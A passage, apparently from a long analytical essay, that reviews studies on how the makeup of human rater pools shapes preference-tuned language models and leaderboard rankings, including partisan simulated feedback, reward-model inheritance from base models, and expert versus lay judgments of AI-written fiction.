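| One rater's rating for each response | −0.146 |
| Only responses with unanimous ratings | −0.039 |

Using a two-point rating scale instead of a five-point one worsened the result by 0.044, slightly more than the gap between female and male feedback. Replacing individual ratings with a majority vote worsened it by 0.084, more than twice that gap. When the researchers trained for both qualities at once, DPO lowered toxicity by 0.159, while GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, lowered it by 0.020.

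The researchers conclude that majority voting discards useful information about disagreement, but their figures support a narrower claim. An average of 3.1 people rated each response on five options, so they must often have picked three different ones. The researchers broke such ties at random, so a majority vote often amounted to using one person's rating, and the two methods had almost the same effect. The weak result for unanimous ratings may be due to a shortage of data, since people disagreed on 85% of the responses, which would leave only about 260 of the 1,761 for training.

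Averaging the ratings for each response into one worked almost as well as keeping them all. Using every rater's judgment therefore seems to help, but perhaps by cancelling out noise rather than by preserving minority views.

Two developers could therefore hire the same people and still build noticeably different models. The raters' preferences can carry over to both models, but how much they do depends partly on how each developer uses the ratings.

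### Simulated partisan audiences

Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026), in *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, used a much sharper contrast between groups. They tuned two copies of the same model with DPO, one on feedback from an audience of 90% Democrats and 10% Republicans, and the other on feedback from the reverse mix. They simulated the audiences from the answers Democrats and Republicans gave to the Pew polls in OpinionQA.

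The researchers picked 500 poll questions on which the parties differed widely. The base model wrote eight answers to each question, and every answer had to select one of the poll's options. A simulated Democrat then preferred the answer whose option had the most support among real Democrats and rejected the one with the least. Fifty simulated users judged the answers to each question. Afterward, both copies answered 160 new questions, also chosen for wide partisan gaps.

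| Model | Questions on which the two copies gave different answers |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 40.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 20.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 12.1% |

Each figure is an average over five training runs. In every run of every model, the copy with the mostly Democratic audience chose answers that were, on average, relatively more popular with Democrats. For any one model, the chance of this happening in all five runs by luck is 1 in 32.

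The experiment shows that the makeup of an audience can change a model, but, as the researchers say, it does not estimate how much this happens now. Real audiences are much less divided than those in the experiment. In a companion experiment, 1,884 Americans chose among AI systems, and Democrats' and Republicans' choices differed by 10.3 percentage points in one task and 19.9 in another. With two systems and equally large parties, gaps of that size would produce audiences split about 55 to 45 and 60 to 40 by party.

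The simulated users were also more uniform than real ones. If 55% of Democrats had chosen one option and 45% another, every simulated Democrat would prefer the first. The result depended on how intensively the researchers trained the models. With one pass through the data and a lower learning rate, the Qwen copies differed on only 3.1% of questions and the Mistral copies on 3.8%.

Some of the differences between copies probably came from chance in training rather than politics. The main experiment had no two copies tuned on the same mixture of users to measure this effect. A side test with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, partly fills this gap by gradually replacing each copy's own audience with simulated users who represented the whole public.

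| Share of feedback from the whole public | Questions on which the copies differed |
|---|---|
| 0% | 31.9% |
| 25% | 21.3% |
| 50% | 16.9% |
| 75% | 10.0% |
| 100% | 3.8% |

With full pooling, both copies learned from the same population but from different random draws, so 3.8% is a rough measure of how much copies differ by chance alone. Each row comes from a single run, and results vary between runs. In a related test with the same audiences and amount of feedback, the copies differed on 26.9% of questions instead of 31.9%. That 5-point gap is small next to the fall from 32% to 4%, so pooling almost certainly mattered. But it is nearly as large as the effect of adding more simulated users, which raised the difference between copies by about 6 points at each of two steps.

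The copies also differed less in politics than one might expect from the percentages. For each answer, the researchers subtracted its support among Republicans from its support among Democrats. Before pooling, this margin was 5.7 points higher, on average, for the copy with the Democratic audience. Since the copies gave the same answer to about two-thirds of the questions, the average gap on the rest was about 18 points. Even when the copies gave different answers, those answers must often have had similar partisan support.

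Qwen's political shift extended to subjects left out of training. When the researchers left one of four broad areas, such as economic policy, out of training and tested the copies on it, the copies still differed on 34 to 40% of questions, depending on the wording of the prompt. Mistral's shift carried over reliably only to economic questions, and GPT-OSS's was inconsistent.

Törnberg and colleagues also simulated people choosing a model that suited their politics, with each model then learning from its own users. Small initial differences between four models grew as each attracted a more distinct audience. When the researchers assigned the same feedback to models at random, the differences largely disappeared. If companies trained this way, a satisfaction survey of a model's own users would have a pool effect, since those users would have both chosen the model and shaped it.

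### A crossed test with classifiers

An earlier study, *Whose Preferences?* (Lerner, Ash and colleagues, 2024), crossed the groups used for training with the groups used for testing, though for classifiers, not chat models. It recruited 500 people on Mechanical Turk and 500 on Prolific. Each person read 20 pairs of similar, often toxic comments that mentioned different groups, such as Catholics in one and women in the other. They judged whether it would be unfair for a moderator to delete only one comment in a pair, then guessed what the average American would say.

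The researchers combined these answers with an older dataset and trained versions of BERT, an early language model, each to predict one group's answers. They then tested each version on several groups. The table shows the results, averaged as in the two-by-two test. Accuracy is measured so that guessing would score 50%.

| Groups | Trained and tested on the same group | Trained on one group, tested on the other | Difference |
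|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 60.9% | 61.7% | −0.8 |
| White and non-White people | 61.1% | 58.3% | +2.8 |
| People under 38 and people 38 or over | 59.8% | 59.0% | +0.8 |
| Democrats and Republicans | 58.3% | 58.4% | −0.1 |

Only race produced an advantage larger than the variation between the researchers' 20 random splits of the data. Classifiers showed no clear tendency to do best on the group that had trained them. Some groups were easier to predict, whoever had supplied the training data.

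This is weak evidence against a pool effect, because the experiment was unlikely to find one. The classifiers did little better than chance, and they learned people's guesses about the average American instead of those people's own opinions. Two groups with different tastes could make similar guesses. Lerner and colleagues did find that answers from Mechanical Turk and Prolific varied to a similar degree, and that the two platforms supplied similar mixes of people.

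### The same feedback on different base models

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) shows that two reward models fitted to the same choices often disagree, so raters' choices alone don't determine a reward model's preferences. The researchers give a reward model a question such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and have it score every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as an answer. In earlier work, some of the same researchers compared two reward models that one developer had trained on the same preference data. The one built on Google's Gemma scored versions of "Love" highest, and the one built on Meta's Llama scored versions of "Freedom" highest.

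To see whether this pattern was general, the researchers tested ten leading reward models on 54 versions of such questions. They used psychologists' lists of words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "skills", and about relationships, such as "friends". When the question asked for something good, Llama-based reward models ranked achievement words higher and relationship words lower than Gemma-based ones did. The underlying Llama and Gemma models already differed in the same way in the probabilities they gave these words before any reward training.

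Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models, built on Llama and Gemma, with identical data and settings. On 77,000 preference pairs, the two models moved closer together during the first third of training, then stopped with a gap remaining. Roughly 100,000 pairs largely removed the difference, but reward models built on Qwen still differed from the other two. Another team's reward models showed a striking gap after more than 630,000 pairs, though that team's method deliberately preserved more of the base model.

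In these experiments, the raters' shared preference data also moved both models toward a common position. During training, the Gemma model's score rose for "choice" and fell for "neighbors", while the Llama model's score rose for "families" and fell for "accuracy".

The base model influences a finished chatbot a second time because reinforcement learning starts from it. Suppose this training multiplies the odds of a favored response by 2.7, about as much as in the earlier example of a slight preference for certain words. A model that initially chose the favored response 50% of the time would then choose it 73% of the time, but one that started at 20% would reach only 40%, even though the raters' preference is the same in both cases.

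This supports the suggestion that the reward models Elle tested got their opinions largely from their base models, but it does not prove it. The researchers did not measure political opinions, and one-word answers about the greatest thing in the world are very different from answers to survey questions about guns or taxes.

### A political lean from training on facts

Training can also shift a reward model's politics when the training data contains almost no political content. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, trained reward models to score true statements higher than false ones. They used four sets of facts, including science questions and claims checked against Wikipedia, and three sizes of the Pythia base model. They then scored 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements on the same topics.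 In 11 of the 12 combinations of dataset and model size, the left-leaning statements scored higher on average.

Fulay and colleagues had searched the datasets for political content and removed the little they found. They also checked whether false statements and right-leaning statements shared superficial features, such as the word "not". A simple model that saw only short sequences of words reproduced the left lean on one dataset but not on the others. The lean was strongest on climate, energy and labor unions, and it reversed on taxes. The researchers did not establish its cause. It may come from pretraining, or from the test itself, because GPT-3.5 wrote the political statements and may have made one side more convincing.

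The result makes a chatbot's politics weaker evidence of its raters' politics. If training a model to prefer true statements can move it left, then the liberal shift that Santurkar and colleagues measured in OpenAI's tuned models could have come from raters rewarding accuracy, whatever their own politics.

Fulay and colleagues also found a left lean in three open reward models trained on ordinary preference data. Two of these came from OpenAssistant and UltraRM, projects whose reward models Elle had matched most closely with less-educated Southerners. Fulay and colleagues looked at which of two statements scored higher, while Elle's alignment score also depends on how evenly a model spreads its probability over the answers. The same model can therefore appear to have different politics depending on the test.

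### The stage at which stances form

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, tracked when models acquire their positions during training. They used Llama and Qwen base models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and asked them 550 questions on 11 contentious topics, such as abortion and immigration. GPT-4o classified each response as supporting, opposing or neutral.

Supervised training on example answers changed the models quickly. Training a Llama model on WildChat, a collection of users' conversations with GPT-3.5, raised its share of neutral answers on immigration by 0.38 within the first 9% of training. Training the same model on Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers written by an AI model, raised the share of supportive answers by 0.15 and barely changed the share of neutral ones. These shifts matched the datasets, in which 72% of the WildChat examples on related topics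 were neutral and 67% of the Alpaca examples were supportive.

The researchers then did preference training on two popular datasets, one of them Anthropic's, using PPO (the usual reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF), DPO, and a variant of DPO called SimPO. They conclude that this stage caused "minimal to no" change, which is too strong for some of their own figures. On climate change, PPO raised the share of supporting answers by 0.20 and SimPO by 0.27, which is more than Alpaca's effect on immigration. The changes on abortion were mostly 0.1 or less.

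The researchers think the changes were small because the chosen and rejected responses in these datasets rarely took different positions and differed mainly in length, tone and writing style. To test this, they had an AI model write pairs of answers that took opposite sides, then trained models to prefer one side or the other. This time DPO moved the models substantially, though only partway when the training data contradicted what they had learned from the example answers. SimPO moved them modestly. PPO barely moved them because it penalizes moving away from the starting model, and a weaker penalty allowed more change.

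Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* attributes most of Gemini's safety-related behavior to pretraining and supervised training, and little of it to later stages such as reinforcement learning. It cautions that other model families may differ.

Raters who only choose between responses therefore seem to have limited influence on a model's opinions, while people who write example answers may have more. InstructGPT's contractors did both jobs. Consistent with the influence of example answers, OpenAI's earlier tuned models already leaned liberal after learning from such answers alone. Labelers may also influence other developers' models. Training on WildChat teaches a model to imitate GPT-3.5, including whatever habits OpenAI's labelers encouraged.

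The finding is less reassuring about taste. If chosen and rejected responses differ mainly in length, tone and style, preference training teaches those qualities. Voters on sites like Arena respond to them too. A model could keep the politics of its base model and still learn to write the way its raters like, and its win rate would reflect its style far more than its politics.

### Who judged the tuned models

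None of these studies could test for a pool effect, because none had the groups that supplied the feedback judge the resulting models.

| Study | How the researchers measured the result |
|---|---|
| Ali and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini scored responses, and two experts checked 50 of them |
| Törnberg and colleagues | Comparison with earlier poll answers |
| Lerner and colleagues | Each group's unseen answers, used to test classifiers that write no text |
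| Christian and colleagues | Reward scores for words on psychologists' lists |
| Fulay and colleagues | Reward scores for political statements written by GPT-3.5 |
| Bhatia and colleagues | GPT-4o classified responses, and two of the researchers checked 100 |

Lerner and colleagues came closest, because their test answers came from the groups themselves. Törnberg and colleagues point out that nobody has shown that users can tell their two copies apart, and suggest a blind experiment in which people choose between them.

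In the study by Ali and colleagues, models tuned on liberal feedback gave emotionally aware responses about 5 percentage points more often than those tuned on conservative feedback. If liberal raters always picked the more emotionally aware of two responses and chose at random when there was no difference, they would prefer the liberal-tuned model only about 52.5% of the time. The pool effect could be larger if the models also differed in ways that GPT-4o-mini did not score, but an effect of 2.5 points would be hard to detect even with 1,000 comparisons in each cell of the two-by-two test.

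Training on simulated partisan feedback could have a larger effect. If Democrats preferred the Democratic copy of Qwen on every question where the two copies differed, and had no preference on the rest, they would choose it about 70% of the time. The real figure would be lower because many of those differences were not partisan. It would also apply only to questions that sharply divide the parties, and only after training on audiences far more lopsided than those AI companies seem to have.

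## Whether a different group of raters picks a different winner

The third premise of the argument about overlap is that other raters do not share the training raters' taste. Several studies have compared the choices of different groups of raters. Changing the raters usually reorders a ranking of chat models only a little, but it can reverse the result when they compare AI prose with a skilled writer's.

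### Crowdworkers and experts on the same pairs

Two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged every pair in MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 pairs of responses from six models, so the two groups can be compared on the same pairs. Jha counted only the 2,885 pairs on which each group was unanimous, which are probably the easier ones, and found opposite winners on 9.2% of them but an identical ranking of the models. The two experts disagreed with each other half the time, and when a group is split, its verdict depends on the researcher's rule for breaking ties. Across the rules Jha tried, the share of pairs with opposite winners ranged from 2.5% to 29.8%.

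MT-Bench, another dataset with six models, contains judgments by its own authors and by experts they recruited. The two groups ranked the models identically, though they picked opposite winners on 8.5% of the 246 items where each group was unanimous.

Opposite verdicts on single pairs mostly cancel when a researcher averages them into a win rate. Replacing MultiPref's experts with its crowdworkers moved the six models' win rates by between −2.1 and +2.8 points, with a standard deviation of 1.9. Two neighboring models trade places only if their shifts differ by more than the gap between them. That difference has a standard deviation of 2.6 points. If it follows a bell curve, the chance of a swap depends on the gap like this:

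| Gap between neighboring models in MultiPref | Chance that a change of raters swaps them |
|---|---|
| 11.1 points | Almost none |
| 2.9 points | 13% |
| 2.8 points | 14% |
| 2.5 points | 17% |
| 0.8 points | 38% |

None of the five pairs swapped, which Jha attributes partly to luck. Longer leaderboards have smaller gaps between models. Jha spread different numbers of models evenly over the same range of win rates and estimated the chance that switching raters would change the rank of at least one. It was 28% for six models, 86% for ten and 99.97% for twenty. Models on real leaderboards are bunched more tightly, which makes a swap even more likely. The 28% is probably too low for MultiPref, since its closest pair alone had a 38% chance of swapping. The same calculation with MultiPref's actual gaps gives roughly 60%.

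Some of the shift is due to chance rather than a difference in taste. Each model appears in about 3,500 pairs, so even if the two groups disagreed only at random, their win rates for a model would differ by about 1 point. The true difference between crowdworkers and experts is probably between 1 and 2 points, far below the 9-point pool effect assumed earlier for the contests of 2020 to 2022.

Jha also had three AI models judge 2,500 of the pairs, showing each pair in both orders. The table covers the pairs on which a judge gave the same verdict both times.

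| AI judge | Agreed with the crowd | Agreed with the experts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B | 53.8% | 46.9% | 6.9 points |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 47.9% | 42.7% | 5.2 points |
| Gemma-4-26B | 46.9% | 43.2% | 3.7 points |

All three judges agreed more with the crowd. Jha suggests that developers may have trained them on preferences collected from paid crowdworkers, which would make the judges' preferences resemble the crowd's. Training raters would then have directly influenced a later evaluation, but Jha could not test this without knowing where the judges' preference data came from. Jha had first blamed noisy labels, but withdrew that explanation because it predicts a larger lean toward the crowd in the more consistent judges, and they leaned less. The lean is also small compared with the judges' inconsistency. Swapping the order of the two responses reversed their verdicts on 24%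 to 45% of pairs.

### Rankings by country, age and language

MultiPref's two groups were both paid annotators. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) covers a much wider range of people. Its 1,500 participants, whose ratings PRISM-X later used for training, talked with 21 models. The researchers limited the models' replies to about 50 words so that length would not sway the ratings, then compared the overall ranking with the rankings from particular groups. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among participants in the United States than it did overall. The 7-billion-parameter Llama ranked seven places lower in Asia, and Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher in Africa.

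These are the largest movements in each group, and some are probably due to chance. When the researchers drew 100 participants at random, almost any of the top ten models could come out ahead. Rankings also depended on the subject of the conversation. Zephyr-7B did well on controversial subjects and poorly when people could talk about anything, while Claude 2 did the reverse. Participants rated their own conversations, so a model's higher rank in Africa could come from what people there asked as well as what they liked.

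The researchers also simulated letting 100 people choose one model for everyone. They took the model each sample rated highest and measured how much the rest of the population liked it. All-male samples tended to leave people who weren't men worse off than representative samples did, and all-white samples did the same to people who weren't white. No model suited most people. The most popular one in the US sample beat three random rivals 45% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

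Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, recruited 23,404 people in the United States and Britain, who each held the same conversation with two anonymous models and picked the better one. All three work for Prolific, which sells access to raters and so benefits if the choice of raters matters. They ranked 28 models overall and within each group of raters. A model's rank within a group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places for age groups, 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups.

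Each group supplied only 130 to 190 comparisons per model, so chance would change some of the rankings. But chance should affect the three kinds of group about equally, which suggests that the larger figure for age is real. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans under 35 and fifth among those 55 and over. In Britain, it ranked second in the younger group and tenth in the older one.

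The top of the ranking changed less. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall, with a 95.6% probability of being the best model. It had also led Arena in April 2025 and came first in the SEAL Showdown before Scale adjusted for style. Arena's visitors, Scale's contributors and Prolific's members are different pools, so a taste peculiar to one of them cannot explain the result. They could agree because the model is better or because all three share a preference.

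Language seems to divide voters more than age does. In *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026) split about 89,000 Arena votes on 52 models by the language of the conversation. Across language families, the ranks of the top five models overall differed from their global ranks by 5 to 14 places on average. Grok 4, one of the five, came last among voters using Afro-Asiatic languages, which include Arabic and Hebrew.

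Some of these rankings rest on very few votes, since the researchers left out only groups with fewer than 50. Random groups of votes produced much smaller differences between models than language groups did, so chance does not fully explain the differences. But a model may write worse Arabic than its rivals, in which case a different winner reflects the models' quality rather than the raters' taste.

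Moondra and colleagues also report that five rankings together account for over 96% of the votes, while the single global ranking accounts for 21%. The measure counts a vote if any one of the rankings predicts it well, so high coverage is easy to reach. Two opposite rankings with wide gaps between models would account for nearly every vote, even if people had voted at random.

Stable rankings of models are weak evidence about contests between models and people. Under the taste formula, a pool's liking for a style affects the result only if the two competitors differ in that style. If most chat models have learned similar habits from similar raters, their shared style doesn't affect contests between them, but it still affects contests with human writers.

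### Trained writers and general readers

In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Tuhin Chakrabarty, Jane Ginsburg and Paramveer Dhillon had two very different groups judge the same human and AI prose. The researchers hired 28 writers from leading American master's programs in creative writing to produce passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 celebrated authors, such as Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. They gave the same instructions to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, the leading models of 2024. The instructions included 20 excerpts from the author being imitated and an outline of the content.

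The 28 writers and 516 college-educated readers from Prolific then judged pairs of one human and one AI passage. The writers never judged their own work, and nobody was told which passage was which. In one task the judges chose the better-written passage. In another they saw the author's original and chose the passage closer to its style. The researchers repeated the test after fine-tuning GPT-4o (training it further) on the complete works of each of 30 living authors.

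The results are odds ratios, which divide the odds that readers choose the AI passage by the odds that they choose the human one. A ratio of 1 means no preference, and a ratio above 1 favors the AI. Because readers must choose one or the other, the ratio equals the square of the AI's odds, which makes a preference look stronger than the win rate does. If readers choose the AI passage 60% of the time, its odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5, and the ratio is 2.25. The table shows each ratio with the AI's approximate win rate.

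| Readers | Question | AI with ordinary prompting | AI fine-tuned on the author's books |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained writers | Better written | 0.13 (27%) | 1.87 (58%) |
| General readers | Better written | 1.82 (57%) | 5.42 (70%) |
| Trained writers | Closer to the author's style | 0.16 (29%) | 8.16 (74%) |
| General readers | Closer to the author's style | 1.06 (51%) | 16.65 (80%) |

With ordinary prompting, the two groups of readers picked different winners. The win rates in the two groups were 30 points apart, or about 1.3 in log-odds, more than three times the pool effect assumed for the early contests. After fine-tuning, both groups preferred the AI, and the general readers did so by a wider margin.

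*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) reports a higher figure for the 28 experts, who preferred human writing to prompted AI in 82.7% of cases. A majority vote of three readers would favor the human passage about 82% of the time if each reader independently picked it about 73% of the time. The two papers' figures are therefore compatible, but the larger one overstates how often a single expert preferred the human passage.

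### Default style and machine authorship

The trained writers seem to have objected to chatbots' usual style rather than to machine authorship, since they preferred other machine-written passages once the style changed. Results from Pangram, an automatic detector, support this interpretation. Pangram flagged 97% of the prompted passages as AI-written but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Among the prompted passages, each one-unit rise in the detector's score cut the odds that a trained writer would choose a passage for style by a factor of 6.3. General readers' choices were much less sensitive to the score.

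In a statistical analysis of the trained writers' choices, cliché density accounted for 16.4% of the link between a passage's detector score and its unpopularity. Three measured features of the text together accounted for 25.4%, leaving most of the link unexplained. After fine-tuning, the share due to clichés fell to 1.3%, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Fine-tuning also improved the passages in ways both groups noticed, since the AI's win rate rose among general readers too. For writing quality, the log-odds of the AI winning rose by about 1.3 among the trained writers and 0.5 among the general readers. Better quality alone would have raised them equally in both groups, so the extra 0.8 is the advantage the AI gained from losing a style that trained writers disliked more than general readers did.

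These four results for writing quality can be arranged like the two-by-two test, with the prompted and fine-tuned models as the two models and the general readers and trained writers as the two pools. If the prompted models suit general readers and the fine-tuned ones suit trained writers, the matched win rates are 57% and 58% and the mismatched ones are 27% and 70%. The matched average is 9 points higher, which happens to equal the pool effect in the invented example.

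The result is not a true pool effect, because neither group of readers had supplied the training data. The conditions also differed in that the prompted passages came from three models imitating 50 authors, while the fine-tuned ones came from GPT-4o alone, imitating 30. But the result does show that two groups of readers can differ enough in taste, and two versions of a model can differ enough in style, to produce an effect of that size.

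It is less clear that preference training created the style the writers disliked, because fine-tuning on books would overwrite habits from every earlier stage, including supervised training on example answers. *The Reader is the Metric* (Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno, 2025) cites one piece of evidence that points to preference training. Another team measured originality by how little of a text could be pieced together from snippets found on the web, and found that models' originality fell by about 30% after methods such as RLHF.

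### Low agreement and the writers' own taste

The general readers barely agreed with one another about the quality of prompted passages. Their Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.08, compared with 0.41 among the trained writers. At a 57% win rate, this means that two general readers picked the same passage only about 55% of the time. One could object that their verdict is mostly noise.

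Noise cannot produce the result, though, because random choices only move a win rate toward 50%. Replacing 40% of the trained writers' choices with coin flips would have raised the AI's win rate from 27% to 36%, still far below the general readers' 57%. The general readers' average is also fairly precise, with a plausible range of 55% to 59%, because they made thousands of judgments. The objection is stronger for style, where the general readers' 51% could mean that they saw no difference, did not try hard, or had opposite tastes that canceled out.

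To guard against carelessness, the researchers had readers explain each choice in two or three sentences, and excluded people who rushed or had AI write their explanations. They attribute the low agreement to diverse tastes. If so, the 57% depends on who signed up, and a different group could have the opposite preference. Two other large groups also leaned toward the AI writing. The researchers report that 54% of more than 86,000 readers preferred the AI passages in a blind quiz by *The New York Times*, and Porter and Machery's participants, who seldom read poetry, tended to prefer ChatGPT's poems. The *Times* readers chose to take a quiz about AI writing, so they are not a random sample either.

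The trained writers are not a neutral standard. All 28 came from American programs, including those at Iowa, Michigan, New York University and Columbia, and they judged passages by one another. They had learned similar ideas of good prose and may have recognized the habits of their own kind of workshop. Their 73% preference for human writing could therefore be inflated by the overlap between writers and judges, just as an AI's win rate can be inflated by overlap between the people who train it and the people who evaluate it. Fiction writers with no connection to such programs might have chosen the prompted passages more often.

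Chakrabarty and Dhillon interviewed 21 of the writers after telling them which of the passages they preferred were written by AI. Many said they could no longer tell good AI prose from human prose, and some began to question the criteria they had used. The interviews show that the writers' blind choices had not followed their beliefs about AI, which makes those choices a more trustworthy record of their taste.

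### What each group looks for

Chakrabarty and Dhillon report that lay judges' written explanations mostly mentioned flow, organization and clarity, and often praised a passage for being "easier to follow". Experts wrote about narrative voice, the inner life of characters, imagery and syntax. Chat models are good at clarity, and a clear passage with a weak voice can win among lay judges but lose among experts.

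Marco and colleagues looked for the same divide without asking readers for reasons. They combined five datasets, with 1,471 stories and 101 readers, and measured 17 features of each story, such as sentence length, readability and how much its emotional tone varies. They trained a separate model for each reader to predict which of two stories that reader had rated higher, then sorted the readers into two clusters by which features the predictions depended on most.

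One cluster was mostly lay readers, whose ratings depended more on sentence structure, vocabulary and readability. The other was mostly critics and professional writers, whose ratings depended more on themes, rhetorical variety and shifts of emotion. The clustering did not use the readers' professions. The table shows how often readers in four of the datasets preferred the AI stories.

| Readers | Human writers | AI writers | Preference for AI |
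|---|---|---|---|
| 68 business students | Average writers | A small fine-tuned model | 57.6% |
| 10 literature students | Writing students | 12 different models | 23.0% |
| 6 literary critics and scholars | The novelist Patricio Pron | GPT-4 | 13.1% |
| 7 critics and writers | *New Yorker* authors | GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 | 2.2% |

The rates fall as the readers become more expert, but the human-written stories also get better. Business students might also have preferred *New Yorker* stories to GPT-3.5's. The clusters have a related weakness, because each reader judged stories from only one dataset. A feature can predict someone's ratings only if it varies among the stories that person read, so readers of the same dataset may seem to have similar tastes because of the stories they were given. The study is consistent with a divide between lay and expert taste, but the experiment with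 trained writers and Prolific readers is stronger evidence because both groups judged the same passages.

*Can Artificial Intelligence Write Like Borges?* (Aleman Manzanarez, de la Cruz Arana and colleagues, 2025) cannot show whether a different group of raters would pick a different winner, because no group rated both human and AI stories. The study used very short stories in Spanish. Five literary scholars rated six human stories, and 16 members of a reading club rated six AI stories. The club members' average scores were 2.7 to 2.9 out of 5 for ChatGPT-3.5's stories and 2.4 to 2.7 for those of a smaller model trained on Spanish microfiction. The scholars' averages for the human stories ran from 2.0 to 3.1, but the two groups may have used the scale differently.

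In *LLMs Generate Kitsch*, Klinge, Ortlieb and Koller (2026) propose that general readers like AI prose because it is kitsch, meaning competent, conventional work that appeals to emotions most people share. They cite psychological research showing that people like things they can take in quickly, and they argue that a reward model trained on users' approval pushes a chatbot toward such writing. To test whether readers notice, they paired ten prize-winning short stories with stories GPT-4o wrote from the same premises. Readers from Prolific generally enjoyed the AI stories more.

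Which story readers found kitschier depended on what they meant by the word. People who took kitsch to mean sentimental or emotionally manipulative writing picked the AI story in 85% of their judgments, while people who took it to mean bad art picked it in only 32%. The different definitions are enough to explain the opposite winners, even if both groups saw the stories the same way.

If nearly all non-specialists like text that is easy to read, the general readers' preference is a shared bias, and overlap with the training raters adds little to it. Klinge and colleagues did not compare models before and after preference training, so their experiment does not show where the appeal of easy reading comes from.

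Experts sometimes prefer AI answers to human ones. In *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, 43 licensed mental health clinicians rated answers to letters from a newspaper advice column without knowing who had written them. They scored the AI's answers higher for emotional empathy (3.45 against 3.05 out of 5) and motivational empathy (3.66 against 3.27). The AI also scored higher for scientific quality (3.46 against 3.21), but that difference could be chance. Like the health professionals who preferred ChatGPT's answers to Reddit questions, these clinicians were judging practical advice, where even specialists value clarity and warmth. Literary training may teach people to distrust those qualities.

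### Familiarity with AI text

Raters who read AI text every day might come to like it, since people tend to prefer what is familiar and easy to process. They might also tire of it, as some of Juzek and Ward's participants seem to have tired of "delve". Familiarity matters for overlap because training raters read a lot of AI text, and evaluation raters increasingly do too.

Most of the evidence links familiarity with warmer attitudes, but the effects are small. In *Thoughtful, Confused, or Untrustworthy* (2025), people who used AI writing tools every day felt more comfortable reading generated text than people who used them less, but frequency of use explained less than 1% of the variation in comfort. *A perceptual bias of AI Logical Argumentation Ability in Writing* (2025) found that frequent users rated AI writing higher than occasional users did for efficiency (3.58 against 3.27) and logic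 (3.69 against 3.49), but almost the same for style (2.89 against 2.86). A learned taste should show most clearly in style, so these results only weakly support the idea that exposure makes people like how AI writes.

People who like AI writing also have more reason to use it, so these comparisons cannot show that exposure changed anyone's taste. Attitudes also don't reliably predict blind choices. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) found that raters tended to prefer scientific texts that an AI model had revised, especially for clarity and excitement, although participants expressed generally negative views of AI writing. In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025), readers who knew more about AI reacted more tolerantly on learning that a writer had used it, but this doesn't show whether they liked the prose.

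In a blind trial reported in *Patients Prefer Human Empathy, but Not Always Human Wording*, 129 people compared hospital discharge texts by clinicians with versions by GPT-5. The clinician's text was preferred by 47 people and GPT-5's by 43, while 39 had no preference. Participants' experience with AI tools did not significantly predict how much more empathetic they found one text than the other. However, a study of this size could miss a modest effect, and discharge instructions leave little room for differences in style.

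### General readers as stand-ins for training raters

The gap between trained writers and general readers is evidence about overlap only if the general readers resemble the people who trained the models. The researchers accepted only native-born residents of the United States and Britain with a college degree and a perfect record on Prolific. These readers resemble Anthropic's early crowdworkers more than InstructGPT's contractors, and the developers of the three models tested have not described their training raters in comparable detail.

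Trained writers may also be in the training pool, since Outlier's paid specialists include writers. If a developer had paid graduates of writing programs to rate fiction, the trained writers' dislike of the prompted passages would show that the training had not taught the model their taste.

The results also fit the idea of a learned taste only loosely. The AI's win rate with general readers rose from 57% to 70% when the models' default style was removed, but it should have fallen if those readers had chosen the AI's writing because they liked that style. They may have liked the style but liked the better prose more, or they may never have cared much about the style. The trained writers' choices show that the default style loses votes with some readers, but no comparison here measures how many votes it wins with the people whose judgments produced it.
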